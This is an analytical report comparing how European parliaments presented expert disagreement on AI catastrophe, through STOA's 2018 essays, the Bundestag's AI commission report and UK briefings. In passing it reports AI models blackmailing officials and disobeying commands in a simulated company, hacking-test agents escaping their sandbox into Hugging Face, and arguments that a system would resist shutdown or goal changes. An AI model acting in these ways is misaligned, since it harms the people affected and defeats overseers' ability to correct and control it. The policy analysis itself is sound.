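# Presenting expert disagreement on speculative AI risk to parliaments: opposing essays, commission reports with minority opinions, and neutral briefings

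## The disputed risk, the three parliaments, and what a faithful account must contain

Since the late 2010s, members of several European parliaments have asked experts whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could one day cause a catastrophe, and the experts have disagreed. Three parliaments presented that disagreement in different forms. The European Parliament published four signed essays in 2018 without a common conclusion. The German Bundestag had politicians and outside experts negotiate a single report, which appeared in 2020 with signed minority opinions. The UK Parliament relies on short neutral briefings, in which its staff summarise evidence and views without making recommendations. This section explains the risk, who stood behind each text, and what a lawmaker ought to find in it.

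### The risk, and three questions about it

The worry is that people will build an AI system that surpasses them and then be unable to correct or stop it. The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), reviewing the book, explained its title as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Here, superintelligence means an AI system that clearly surpasses humans across the whole range of intellectual abilities, and loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The risk is speculative because there is no record of it happening, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning and forecasts. Calling it speculative is not a judgement on the quality of that reasoning.

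Before a debate on 8 January 2026, the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper house, described two ways people could lose control of AI. It drew on the *International AI safety report*, which 30 countries had commissioned. In the passive case, people stop supervising a system, perhaps because its decisions are too fast or too opaque to check, because staff trust automated output too readily, or because competition pushes firms to automate more than they can oversee. In the active case, the system undermines control. Someone may have designed it to do so, or its developers may have specified its goals badly, so that it evades oversight to pursue something they never intended.

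Experts who argue about this are often answering different questions. Will anyone build such a system at all? When? And would it be dangerous?

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* recorded a split in 2023 over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people over most tasks) is possible. Officials had consulted more than 50 experts, and some of them thought it was not. Among those who saw a path from existing systems, one group expected more computing power and data to be enough, while another thought progress would stall without new designs and better hardware. In the European Parliament's collection (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*, official Spanish edition, 2018), Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argued that intelligence grows only under the pressure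 of hard and varied problems, and that each kind of problem needs its own structure. A system left to modify itself would therefore lack the pressure to become more intelligent, and he concluded that runaway AI will not occur.

Estimates in the UK government paper of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 or never. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, and the officials warned that many who claim it is imminent have a commercial interest in saying so.

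Bentley wrote that even if someone did build a superintelligence, no evidence shows that it would want to harm people, who will shape AI to their needs as they have shaped crops, livestock and pets. By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, argued in a statement to the US Senate that an AI could have harmful goals without hating humans, and that the simplest way to lose control would be for a person to instruct a powerful autonomous system to put its own preservation first. *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017) summarises a third position, held by the statistician Olle Häggström, that the chances of serious harm may be small and little understood, but the harm would be so grave that we must take them seriously.

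An expert can hold any combination of these answers. Bentley denies both that superintelligence will arrive and that it would be hostile, and refuting one claim would not refute the other. Miles Brundage, the technology-policy researcher who reviewed Bostrom's book, opens *Scaling Up Humanity*, his contribution to the 2018 collection, by separating the range of opinion on timing from the range of opinion on benefit and harm. A lawmaker who hears only that "experts think it is a long way off" has not learned what they think about the danger.

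### What was speculative in 2018, and what people have observed since

When the European Parliament published its essays, nearly everything about this risk was still in the future. Bentley compared AI components to the gears and springs of a machine, which may break but cannot turn into a killer robot. A year later, in *Why artificial intelligence matters*, a briefing for the same parliament, Philip Boucher (2019) contrasted diagnostic tools, which were "already here", with self-replicating robots that might matter "centuries from now". He called the robots "a speculated and unlikely future".

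In 2023 the UK government paper reported that autonomous agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps on their own, frequently got stuck in a loop. By January 2026 the House of Lords Library cited an experiment in which researchers gave AI models harmless business goals inside a simulated company. Some of the models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. The Library still reported that experts agreed on one point, that current systems could not undermine human control.

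Six months later, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills got out of their test area and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that OpenAI had taken a week to notice, and that the FBI had heard of the incident by then.

The incident weakens the comparison with gears and springs, because software acted outside the scope its makers had set and they did not notice for days. But it does not settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe. According to the UK government paper, an existential threat would require systems that outpace the measures against them, gain control over critical systems, and avoid being switched off. In July the agents got past one company's safeguards for about a week. Breaking into a firm that hosts AI models does not amount to controlling a power grid or a weapon, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once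 it knew.

Both camps can therefore reconcile the event with their views. Those who fear loss of control can point to a real case of agents leaving their permitted scope unnoticed, and ask what a more capable system would do with a week. Sceptics can call it a security failure for which a company is responsible. That is close to the position Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) had already taken for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. The three take long-term risks seriously but hold that talk of superintelligence gets in the way of effective governance. The two camps still disagree about extrapolating from weaker systems to stronger ones, and defences may improve too. Bengio conceded that confidence is limited when nobody has reproduced a danger in a laboratory, but he still judged catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one".

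### Who commissions, who writes, who reads

STOA is the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, and its initials come from an older name. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit on the panel and commission its work. Filote and Furman (2024) reported that Christian Ehler, a German MEP, was re-elected as chair for the current term. Outside contractors write many of the studies after a public call for tenders, under rules that CORDIS, the EU's research information service, described in 2004. STOA's own staff write others, such as Boucher's (2020) study of AI. The intended readers are the Parliament's committees, its members and their staff (Kuljanic and Millar, 2019). Unusually, the 2018 essays grew out of a public event on optimism about AI. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish MEP on the panel, had asked for the event, and four of its speakers turned their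 talks into papers.

The Bundestag uses a study commission, or *Enquete-Kommission*, to prepare decisions on a broad and important subject, and must set one up if a quarter of its members ask. Members of parliament and outside experts, whom the parliamentary groups choose, sit on the commission and write its report together. The commission on AI began work in 2018 with 19 of each. Any commission member who cannot accept a passage may attach a signed minority opinion, and the finished report goes to the whole Bundestag and to the public.

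The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both Houses of the UK Parliament, and a board of MPs, peers and outside specialists oversees its programme. Its advisers, often with doctoral researchers on placement, interview people on different sides of a subject, read the literature and send their drafts to external reviewers. Their best-known product is the POST note, a briefing of a few pages for members who may have an hour to prepare for a debate. The libraries of the two Houses write for the same readers under the same duty of impartiality. The Lords Library's January 2026 briefing draws partly on a December 2023 POST explainer for its basic definitions.

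### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about policy

Expert disagreement concerns facts and probabilities, such as whether current methods can lead to superintelligence or how likely people are to lose control of it. Political disagreement concerns what to do. People can easily agree on one and disagree on the other. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred may disagree about a ban on superintelligence because they differ on how much growth they would give up to avoid that risk. Two others may give estimates that differ tenfold and both vote for compulsory testing. Experts have a special claim to be heard on the probabilities, but not on the trade-offs, which voters elect members of parliament to settle.

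A text can blur this line without containing a false statement, and Giménez Barbat's foreword to the 2018 essays is a clear case. She began by telling legislators that they must resist the temptation to legislate on problems that do not exist. She then called the fear of a superintelligence turning on humanity exaggerated, a product of our ancestral pessimism, and cited Bentley for the view that it is a myth. In the next sentence she said in her own voice that the idea that AI could lead robots to want to dominate the world was "pura ciencia ficción" (pure science fiction).

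Her advice follows only if the problem does not exist, and the authors disagreed about whether it does. Häggström, a few pages later, was one of those who thought the danger worth taking seriously. A member who accepted the foreword would have taken a side in that dispute while believing she had only agreed to a sensible rule about lawmaking. The official synopsis of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018) combines the two questions more mildly, presenting the authors in a single clause as diverging on whether we should fear AI and on how to proceed with it.

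The Lords Library discussed the likelihood and impact of losing control of AI in one section and listed proposals for action in another, naming the organisation behind each. The proposals included a call by the campaign group ControlAI for a ban on developing superintelligence.

### Five tests of a faithful account

No parliament has published a standard for this comparison, so this report uses five tests of its own, set out below. They draw on research into communicating uncertainty, above all the 2019 review by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. The review lists expert disagreement as one of four sources of scientific uncertainty, alongside natural variation, poor measurement and limited knowledge. It also distinguishes direct uncertainty, about a claim itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the underlying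 evidence. Both are large for AI catastrophe. The review is an imperfect fit because it covers things that people could in principle find out now, which excludes a future catastrophe. It does note, however, that missing knowledge makes up a good part of most judgements about future risks.

The first requirement is range, which means that the account must include each serious view in a form its holders would accept. The 2018 foreword also fails this requirement. It dismisses the idea of robots that want to dominate the world, but Bengio's argument requires only a capable system with a badly chosen goal.

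The second test is weight, meaning whether the reader learns how many experts hold each view. Van der Bles and colleagues quote Barack Obama's recollection of the evidence that Osama bin Laden was in a particular compound. Some intelligence officers put the chance at 30 or 40 per cent, others at 80 or 90, and he concluded that it was "basically 50–50". Whether that was a fair reading depends on how many officers gave each estimate, which the quotation omits. Much writing on AI risk also omits these numbers, although surveys of researchers could help to supply them.

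A faithful account must also name the premises on which experts disagree, because a member of parliament who reads only that opinions differ can't tell what evidence should change the experts' minds. The description of the two groups in the UK government's consultation meets this standard. One group expects larger models to keep improving, and the other thinks progress will require new designs, so the first group would have to reconsider if larger models stopped improving.

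The fourth test concerns the tail, the unlikely but very bad outcomes. The reader should learn both how probable the worst case is and how severe it would be. Van der Bles and colleagues urge communicators to keep the size of an effect separate from the certainty about it. In their example, processed meat has a small effect as a carcinogen, but the certainty that it is one is high. For AI catastrophe, the effect would be large but the certainty is low, and a reader who confuses the two will either panic or dismiss the risk.

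Words alone convey probability badly. The same review describes a study with samples from 24 countries, in which people read the verbal probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They took low probabilities to be higher, and high ones lower, than the panel intended. Printing numerical ranges beside the words brought readers much closer to the intended meaning. The UK government's 2023 paper says that an existential threat cannot be ruled out but that many experts consider it "highly unlikely". This wording conveys the severity of the threat but leaves readers to guess its probability.

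Officials sometimes leave out such doubts for fear of losing trust. Experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) suggest that the loss is modest. Stating uncertainty lowered people's trust in the figure more than their trust in its source, and a numerical range reduced trust less than a vague phrase did.

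Finally, the title, foreword and summary should match the body, since busy readers may read nothing else. The Butler Review found no deliberate distortion in the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons, but it did find that the dossier had not made clear enough the original assessments' warnings about the limits of the intelligence. A framing problem arose on a far smaller scale when Boucher announced the four AI essays in Boucher (2018) in a post on the Parliament's research blog, *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*. The post opened with an endorsement from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had lectured at the workshop but wrote none of the essays. He praised the collection and described many of the hopes and fears around AI as "barely grounded in reality". Boucher's own text below it was even-handed, but a member who clicked through to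 the essays would already have seen Pinker's verdict.

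## The case for opposing signed essays: the European Parliament's 2018 collection

Boucher, the STOA official responsible for the collection, explained below Pinker's endorsement why it held four separate papers. He wrote that scholars from different disciplines start from different traditions about what exists and how people can know it, and lack a common language for settling their disagreements. Many academic debates therefore stay inside one field, and he wanted the fields to meet whether or not they agreed. In his introduction to the collection, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reposted in English, he looked to engineers for the limits of what is technically possible and to social scientists for how technology develops in society. He added that "no discipline has a monopoly on wisdom" and that STOA gave the authors "carte blanche to set out their arguments on their own terms".

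Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, had made the general case for advice of this kind in *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*. He argued that advisers should resist political pressure for a single answer when they are unsure of the possible outcomes or their probabilities, because a single recommendation then hides the assumptions behind it. He proposed "plural and conditional" advice, in which advisers set out several reasonable interpretations and explain which assumptions and values would lead someone to each. Politicians then have to choose openly, and cannot claim later that the experts left them no choice.

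The dispute over AI catastrophe meets Stirling's conditions. Bentley holds that superintelligence will not emerge, while Häggström considers it plausible enough to prepare for. Any statement both could sign would have to omit what matters most in each view. By writing separately, each could make his case as strongly as he wanted and take responsibility for it under his own name.

Readers can also check a signed argument years later. One of Bentley's reasons was that more computing power is not enough, because each new kind of problem needs a newly designed structure. In July 2021 Häggström pointed to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had improved on its predecessor through scale alone. That example weakens Bentley's premise but not his separate claim that a more intelligent AI would have no wish to harm people. A member of parliament who had kept the essay could see which part of the argument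 was now in doubt.

Print was also fairer than the live debate, at least by one participant's account. Häggström (2017) complained in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week* that Bentley had interrupted the other speakers and taken as much microphone time as he could. In the collection, each author has seven or eight pages, including references.

### From a member's request to four essays

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a report on civil law rules for robots. Giménez Barbat recalled in her foreword that many members heard terms such as "electronic personality" for the first time during that debate. She thought useful legislation had to be based on dialogue with experts, so she asked STOA to hold an event on whether people could be optimistic about AI and trust it to benefit society.

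Her question shaped the workshop. Three days beforehand, Boucher (2017) announced it in *Will artificial intelligence really improve our lives?*, giving its title as "Should we fear the future? Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?" He began by noting that people are living longer and healthier lives than ever. Pinker was to introduce rational optimism, and the four panellists would then discuss AI "within this context".

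Pinker gave his lecture as planned on 19 October 2017. Boucher and Lawrie reported that he used several long-run measures of human wellbeing to argue that humanity is making progress and has every reason to be optimistic about the future in general. Such measures are weak evidence about AI catastrophe, because life expectancy would look much the same in the year before an unprecedented disaster as in a world where no disaster was coming.

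Two of the panellists objected to framing the discussion as optimism versus pessimism. According to the same report, Metzinger turned the discussion to rational risk management. Häggström wrote in his essay that he had first taken "rational optimism" for a contradiction in terms, since he regarded both optimism and pessimism as distortions of the evidence. He accepted one version, in which a person holds a well-calibrated view of an uncertain future and acts on the assumption that today's choices may affect it. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (2024), Häggström explained that he had taken up the two words because the organisers had used them so prominently in "the framing and marketing of the event".

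The panellists then wrote up their positions. In *Three papers on AI futurology*, a post of 22 December (Häggström, 2017), Häggström listed his paper as already accepted and described it as a mixture of his preparation for the workshop and his reflections on what the others said there. The European Parliamentary Research Service dates the collection to 26 March 2018, five months after the workshop.

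Boucher drew most of his introduction, including the opening sentence about longer and healthier lives, from the October announcement and the report he and Lawrie wrote afterwards. He named the four authors and their disciplines but did not say what any of them argued or where they contradicted one another. He also suggested that a single rational position on AI, if there were one, would be "more nuanced than unbridled optimism or crippling fear". That is a fair remark about mood, but it does little to help readers understand the essays, because none of the four authors defended either extreme.

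### What each author told legislators about catastrophe

Bentley argued that the danger is a fantasy. His essay in the collection rests on three "laws", which he presented as a lay summary of decades of research. Two are his points about hard problems and specialised structures, and the third is that intelligence requires exhaustive testing. A system that sorts objects by one feature with ten possible values, such as colour, can meet ten kinds of object. With a hundred such features it could meet 10<sup>100</sup> kinds, and Bentley argued that its makers would have to test it across all the situations it was designed for before anyone could trust it. Testing would therefore slow progress more as systems became more capable. He also thought that scare stories could lead to deaths by distracting legislators from safety rules for products already in use, such as driverless cars. In his account,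 exaggerated claims attract heavy investment and new regulation, and when the technology disappoints, the money disappears and the regulation stifles what is left.

In *Scaling Up Humanity*, Brundage wrote about the benefits of AI and told readers that he was covering only that side. He argued that if people overcome the technical, ethical and political difficulties, AI could speed up almost every task, help states keep agreements, and free people from work they do not want. One of those difficulties is the control problem, which means making sure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend and do not resist correction. He called a solution essential and assumed one for the rest of the essay, but he did not predict whether people will find it. He wrote that nobody can say with confidence whether humans will survive to enjoy such a world. A legislator can learn from the essay that control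 matters, but not how likely Brundage thinks people are to lose it.

Häggström gave most of his essay to superintelligence. He asked whether anyone will build such a system and what it would then do, and argued that the risk is real only if someone builds one and it acts dangerously. On the second question he relied on a theory he named after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Under this theory, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent system need not have goals that humans would find sensible. Almost any final goal also gives a system reason to adopt the same few intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping its original goal. A machine with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible would make fewer if someone switched it off or changed its goal, so it would have reason to prevent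 both, even though nobody built in a survival instinct. People would therefore have to get the goals right before the system surpassed human intelligence, and the research needed for that may take decades. Häggström granted that the theory is open to revision, and he argued that a catastrophe is plausible enough to be worth preventing, not that it will happen.

Metzinger made fifteen recommendations to the EU, beginning with a European charter on AI that would lead to a global one, because he feared that companies would move risky research to countries with lax rules. He mentioned catastrophic loss of control only briefly, in a passage on research ethics that asked when it would be rational to abandon a line of research altogether. One of his examples was work that could lead to explosively self-improving systems that do not reliably share human values. He wrote more about another remote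 danger, that researchers might create machines able to suffer, and he wanted the EU to ban research that risks it. He did not estimate the probability of either danger.

Only Bentley and Häggström directly disagree about whether a catastrophe can happen at all. Brundage and Metzinger both treat loss of control as something to prevent, then move on, Brundage to the rewards of success and Metzinger to a programme for government. Only two of the four essays therefore answer the title question.

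### Three readings of the same surveys

Three of the four authors cited a 2017 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI specialists when machines would match or surpass people, and each used it differently.

Bentley first recalled that in 1961 Claude Shannon, one of the founders of computer science, expected a laboratory to produce something not far from the robots of science fiction within ten or fifteen years. He then cited surveys, in which opinions varied widely, that now give AI a 50 per cent chance of surpassing humans at every task within 45 years. This forecast sounded familiar to him, and he expected it to prove just as wrong.

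Brundage started from the variation in opinion that Bentley had mentioned in passing. He cited the same survey for the range of views on timing and another source for the range on benefit and harm. He took no position on the date, and his argument does not depend on one.

Häggström relied mainly on an older survey, in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned the hundred most cited AI researchers. The researchers' estimates were scattered over the whole century and beyond. Häggström concluded that, with opinion so divided, a firm belief in either direction would be unwise, and people should accept that superintelligence may arrive within decades, within centuries or never. He also warned against the common mistake of assuming that an uncertain date must be a distant one.

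Bentley had some reason to distrust forecasts, since Shannon and others in the field have been badly wrong. But if expert forecasts are unreliable, the sensible response is to widen the range of dates. Bentley instead settled on never, which is also a forecast. Häggström (2018) made this objection in *A spectacularly uneven AI report*, posted on his blog four days after the Parliament published the collection. He quoted Bentley's statement that "we are terrible at predicting the future" and remarked that it had not made Bentley any humbler about his own prediction. Häggström's inference is also open to question, because disagreement among experts is a reason for doubt only as long as nobody has an argument that settles the matter, and Bentley believed that his three laws did so. Readers therefore can't use the survey to decide between the two men without first deciding whether the laws hold.

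A member who read only Bentley's essay in the collection would take the survey for more hype, because he did not say that the respondents were AI researchers. The only clue is the title in his reference list, *Evidence from AI Experts*. Yet he had opened the essay by complaining that public debate rarely includes the computer scientists and engineers who build AI and understand it best. If she went on to Häggström's essay, thirteen pages later, she would find AI researchers giving dates within this century, and could work out that many of Bentley's colleagues do not share his certainty. On the blog, Häggström accused Bentley of quoting the survey "in shamelessly misleading fashion" but did not say what was wrong with the quotation. The most plausible complaint is that Bentley left out who the respondents were. The charge still seems too strong, since he gave a forecast from the survey and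 mentioned that opinions differed.

Even a careful reader would learn about timing but very little about danger. The midpoints of the two surveys are about a decade apart, and no author explains that the questions were different. Brundage stated that some experts consider extreme harm likely, with even a risk of human extinction, but he did not say how many, nor did any other author.

### Who could answer whom

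Häggström wrote his essay after the workshop and used it to answer two of the other speakers. He quoted Bentley as saying there that superintelligence "is not going to emerge, that's the point!", and replied that the human brain already shows that a general problem-solver is possible. He thought it would take dogmatic faith to be entirely certain that science will not find another. Pinker had said that the simple way to avoid a machine that seeks its own survival was "don't build such stupid systems!" Häggström wrote that Pinker had missed the point, because a sufficiently intelligent system would probably adopt survival as an intermediate goal whether or not anyone had built that goal in.

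Bentley had no chance to respond in print. Häggström's essay replied to Bentley's talk, not to the essay Bentley published. In the talk, Häggström had heard essentially one argument, that every new problem requires the hard work of inventing another algorithm. The collection therefore contains no answer to Bentley's testing argument, with its 10<sup>100</sup> cases, or to his appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no algorithm does better than all others when performance is averaged over every possible problem.

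Häggström answered both arguments on his blog. He wrote that every engineering project relies on partial testing, and he invited Bentley to count the cases that Microsoft Word's developers would have had to check under Bentley's rule. He argued that the theorem has force only in a world without structure, because it averages over every conceivable problem, however random, whereas real problems have patterns that a general method can exploit. He is right about the theorem, since evolution had already produced a general problem-solver in a world to which Bentley thought it applied. He is also right that nobody tests everything, though Bentley could answer that a fault in a word processor does less harm than one in a self-driving car. Very capable systems are hard to check before they are trusted, and people who fear loss of control rely on the same point. That difficulty is a much better reason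 for caution about deploying such a system than for believing that nobody will build one.

In the blog post, Häggström also judged the chapters themselves. He thought two of them very good, declined out of modesty to grade his own, and called Bentley's "abysmally bad". He considered it "deeply dishonest" of Bentley to write that no evidence suggests a superintelligence would wish to harm people, since Bentley had cited his book and had heard him explain the theory of intermediate goals in Brussels. Häggström was a party to the quarrel, and this accusation goes further than the evidence. Bentley did give a reason, comparing AI with crops and pets that people have bred to suit themselves. But the comparison does not answer Häggström's argument, because it holds only if people succeed in shaping the system's goals, and Häggström's concern was that they might not.

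STOA had given the authors a free hand, so it had little basis for correcting any of this and could not easily require Bentley to address an argument he had heard in October. But it could have asked each author for a one-page reply. Häggström had finished his essay by December, which left three months before publication.

Pinker's case was the harder one to judge from the collection because he wrote no essay for it. An opponent quotes him, and a compliment from him is printed at the back. Readers had only Häggström's version of his case, which was incomplete. Häggström had listed four of Pinker's arguments on his blog, but his essay answered only two. It left out the arguments that the millennium bug had caused no catastrophe and that people imagine superintelligence with a typically male psychology.

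Pinker explained his position more fully in a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduced. He argued that a system that pursued one goal while ignoring all others would be "artificially stupid" rather than intelligent, and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and put it in charge. He also thought that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with a will to power, two traits that happen to occur together in humans.

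The argument continued in January 2019, when Pinker replied to a critic, the existential-risk scholar Phil Torres. According to Häggström's post on that reply, Pinker insisted that "no one would ever implement a machine with the single goal of making paperclips". Häggström answered that giving a machine goals close enough to human ones to avoid catastrophe is difficult and full of subtle traps. Pinker expects that anyone able to build such a machine will also be able to give it sensible goals, whereas Häggström expects this to be much harder than building the machine, and small mistakes in it to be fatal. A page on this disagreement would have been useful to legislators, and it would have fitted easily into an essay by Pinker and a reply.

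Few people seem to have publicly defended the collection against Häggström, and Pinker gave the clearest defence of Bentley. A few days after publication, he tweeted that he "especially" recommended Bentley's essay and that he made similar arguments in his own book, *Enlightenment Now*. Häggström found this astonishing. In his launch post, Boucher had promised only "a stimulating entry point to debates", which the collection provided.

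A better defence holds whether or not one agrees with Bentley. Any publication that gives opponents a free hand will contain a paper that some of them think is bad. With signed essays, at least everyone knows whose paper it is, and the other three authors are not responsible for it. This is an advantage over a joint text, but it helps legislators only if they can recognise a bad argument. Few members know the "no free lunch" theorem, so they needed a reply on the next page from someone who did.

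### How the collection does on the five tests

The format presents a range of views well, because nobody can say that an editor has caricatured a view when its holder writes it down himself. The four essays run from Bentley's denial of the risk to Häggström's warning that a misaligned superintelligence could permanently end human control. The only serious position without its own essay is Pinker's, that superintelligence may come but would not be hostile unless people were foolish. The panel also had no sociologist, although Boucher had called social-scientific expertise essential and he and Lawrie had listed sociology among the workshop's fields.

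The collection fails the test of weight because its four essays are equal in length and don't show how many experts agree with each, which can create false balance. STOA made this worse by inviting one speaker per discipline, so that each view was attached to a profession. The only computer scientist denied the risk, while a statistician, a philosopher and a policy researcher took it seriously. A member could easily conclude that people who build AI are calm and people who write about it are frightened, which is very nearly what Bentley wrote. Häggström pointed out on his blog that leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan took the risk seriously. In the collection, however, he cited Russell only for an open letter on autonomous weapons, so its readers did not learn what Russell thought about superintelligence.

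The great strength of signed essays is that they show each author's reasons. Häggström's two questions show where his opponents disagree with him, since Bentley rejects the claim that superintelligence will arrive and Pinker rejects the claim that it would be dangerous. Brundage lists what has to go right for his optimism to apply. Häggström's and Brundage's essays are conditional in Stirling's sense, because a reader can tell what would change each author's mind. Bentley allows for no conditions under which he might be wrong, so the collection as a whole is plural but only partly conditional. Boucher could have used his introduction to list each author's conclusion and the assumptions it depends on. Without that list, members had to compile it themselves from thirty pages.

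Häggström described the worst case without softening its severity, but he put no number on its probability. Boucher and Lawrie had summarised his talk in October as a claim that the chances of serious harm "may be small and little understood". In the essay he did not call them small, but wrote that the catastrophe was plausible enough to justify working out how to prevent it, which is compatible with either a small or a considerable chance. Bentley put the probability at zero and Häggström put it at some unspecified point above that, so a legislator had no figure to work with. Metzinger supplied the reasoning she would need, in two rules from a policy paper he had helped to write. Costly precautions are worth taking even against unlikely risks if enough is at stake, and nobody should be too confident where experts have reached little consensus. The rules appear at the end of his essay, after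 all fifteen recommendations.

The collection does worst on framing, mostly because of the pages around the essays. In her foreword, Giménez Barbat cited Bentley to call the existential threat a myth, and misstated the opposing view as a fear that superintelligence will inevitably turn against humanity, which none of the four authors claimed. She cited Häggström's essay only once, for an estimate by the consultants McKinsey of the economic value of AI, and did not mention that most of the essay is about catastrophe. The official Spanish edition also gets the figure wrong, giving 30 billion dollars in the foreword and 50 trillion in the essay, though this may be a translator's error. She presented Brundage as a source of optimism and mentioned his conditions without describing them.

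The Parliament printed a disclaimer that the authors alone were responsible for the content, and STOA treated the four of them equally. It put their essays in alphabetical order, a neutral method, but this placed Bentley first, a few pages after a foreword that had already endorsed him. A member reading from the front would have met the sceptical case twice, from a fellow member and then from a computer scientist, before Brundage raised the control problem. The back carried the same endorsement from Pinker that headed Boucher's launch post.

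## The case for a negotiated report with minority opinions: the Bundestag's AI study commission

Bentley and Häggström wrote separate essays, so each could ignore the other's best argument. In a German study commission, members who disagree attend the same drafting meetings. A member who thinks a claim is wrong can object to it there, and whoever wrote it must defend it, change it or find a majority for it as it stands. No one in the European Parliament's collection answered Bentley's claim that developers must test a system in every situation it is built for, but a colleague in a drafting meeting would probably have challenged it.

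Passages that survive negotiation have an authority that no single author can give them. Lothar Schröder, a trade unionist who sat on the Bundestag's AI commission as an expert, and René Röspel, the Social Democrats' lead member on it, published a selection from the final report within weeks of its release. Schröder and Röspel (2020) copied the passages word for word with their page numbers, partly so that trade unionists could quote them when lobbying lawmakers. A sentence that Christian Democrats and people from industry helped to write is harder to dismiss than a union's own demands. Industry also praised the report. Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom (2020), called it a reference work of lasting value, though he was hardly neutral, since one of Bitkom's managers, Susanne Dehmel, had sat on the commission.

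Commission members who disagree with the majority can publish a signed dissent in the same volume, so lawmakers can read the minority's case and see who supports it.

The philosopher John Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore defended this kind of consensus in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). They argued that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists. If the public trusts experts only when they all agree, the experts have a motive to hide their differences, and their discussions get worse. In their view, a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and a persistent minority improves that deliberation. On this view, the Bundestag's dissents strengthen the common text because they are evidence that someone challenged it.

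The argument works only if at least one commission member holds the minority view and the others hear them out. How well the commission met this condition depends on who its members were and how they worked.

### How 38 people wrote one report

The Bundestag set up the commission on 26 June 2018. According to the English executive summary published with the final report (Bundestag, 2020), the members were to work together to investigate existing and future effects of AI on different areas of society and develop recommendations for lawmakers. The commission's full title included the phrase "Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential".

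Under the Bundestag's rules of procedure, the parliamentary groups try to agree on a list of members, whom the president of the Bundestag then appoints. If they can't agree, each group names members in proportion to its strength. The outside experts are full members alongside the politicians. Schröder represented the trade unions on the commission and was on the national executive of the service union ver.di until September 2019.

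The members divided the work among six project groups, which covered business; government; health; work, education and research; mobility; and the media. Each group reviewed how people were already using AI in its field, discussed the problems, and drafted its own report and recommendations. The group on work met from October 2019 to June 2020. The members then covered subjects that had come up across the groups, such as data, law and ethics, in a general report that precedes the six others. When Covid-19 arrived, the groups moved mainly to video conferences, and the commission cancelled its focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland. The commission and its project groups held 94 meetings in total.

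Recommendations needed only a majority. According to a note on the first page of the work group's September 2020 summary, the text gave the position of most of the group's members, and minority opinions would appear only in the final report. The Bundestag used such summaries to present the findings to the public at a livestreamed event on 28 September. For a month, anyone who followed the commission through its summaries saw conclusions without the signed dissents. This is a weakness of the procedure, because journalists and lobbyists are likely to pay most attention at the launch.

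The final report, printed paper 19/23700, appeared on 28 October 2020 and has about 800 pages. Schröder and Röspel count 71 minority opinions and six rejoinders, which are printed replies to a minority opinion. Supporters of the format can point out that members dissented freely and that the rejoinders gave readers a second round of argument, which the European Parliament's collection lacked. But most of the minority opinions had no printed reply, so a lawmaker who wanted to know why the majority had rejected a particular objection would often have had to ask a member.

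### What negotiation did to three disputes

The work group's members had reason to disagree about AI's effect on jobs. In its September summary, the group first admitted that there was little good research on AI and the labour market. It then gave the hopeful argument that in earlier waves of automation, new jobs had always more than made up for those that disappeared. But the group also noted that early studies suggested AI might affect quite different activities, including kinds of mental work that had so far resisted automation, and it asked whether new jobs could make up for losses of that kind.

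A lawmaker who reads this passage learns both positions and the question that divides them, which is whether AI is similar enough to earlier machines for the old pattern to hold. The dispute over catastrophe is similar. Bentley and Häggström disagree about whether people's past success in shaping what they use would carry over to a superintelligence. The commission's 38 members, despite their different loyalties, could evidently have written a fair paragraph about that dispute too.

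The executive summary leaves out most of this. In it, the commission wrote that AI will both "eliminate jobs and create new ones with new demands and requirements", but did not mention that anyone doubts whether the new jobs will be enough. It did call for reliable projections of employment effects, so an attentive reader could guess that the question was open.

The group could also handle a contested claim by attributing it to the person who made it. Sascha Stowasser, an invited expert from an institute for applied work science, judged that existing occupational safety law was sufficient for AI. The group reported this as one expert's assessment and named him in a footnote, so readers can see that the group did not adopt the view as its own.

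A footnote in the business group's provisional summary, *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), records an unnamed minority's view that the state should fund only AI that serves the common good. The same summary mentioned "moonshot" projects, very ambitious, publicly backed ventures, as a way to realise ambitions. Ten months later, the commission's executive summary recommended that the state fund moonshot projects that are "beneficial to society". That is closer to what the minority wanted, though it did not make social benefit a condition for all funding. The printed texts do not show whether the minority brought about the change. Two members of parliament from the Left Party and the expert Florian Butollo still signed a minority opinion on the chapter that contains the recommendation.

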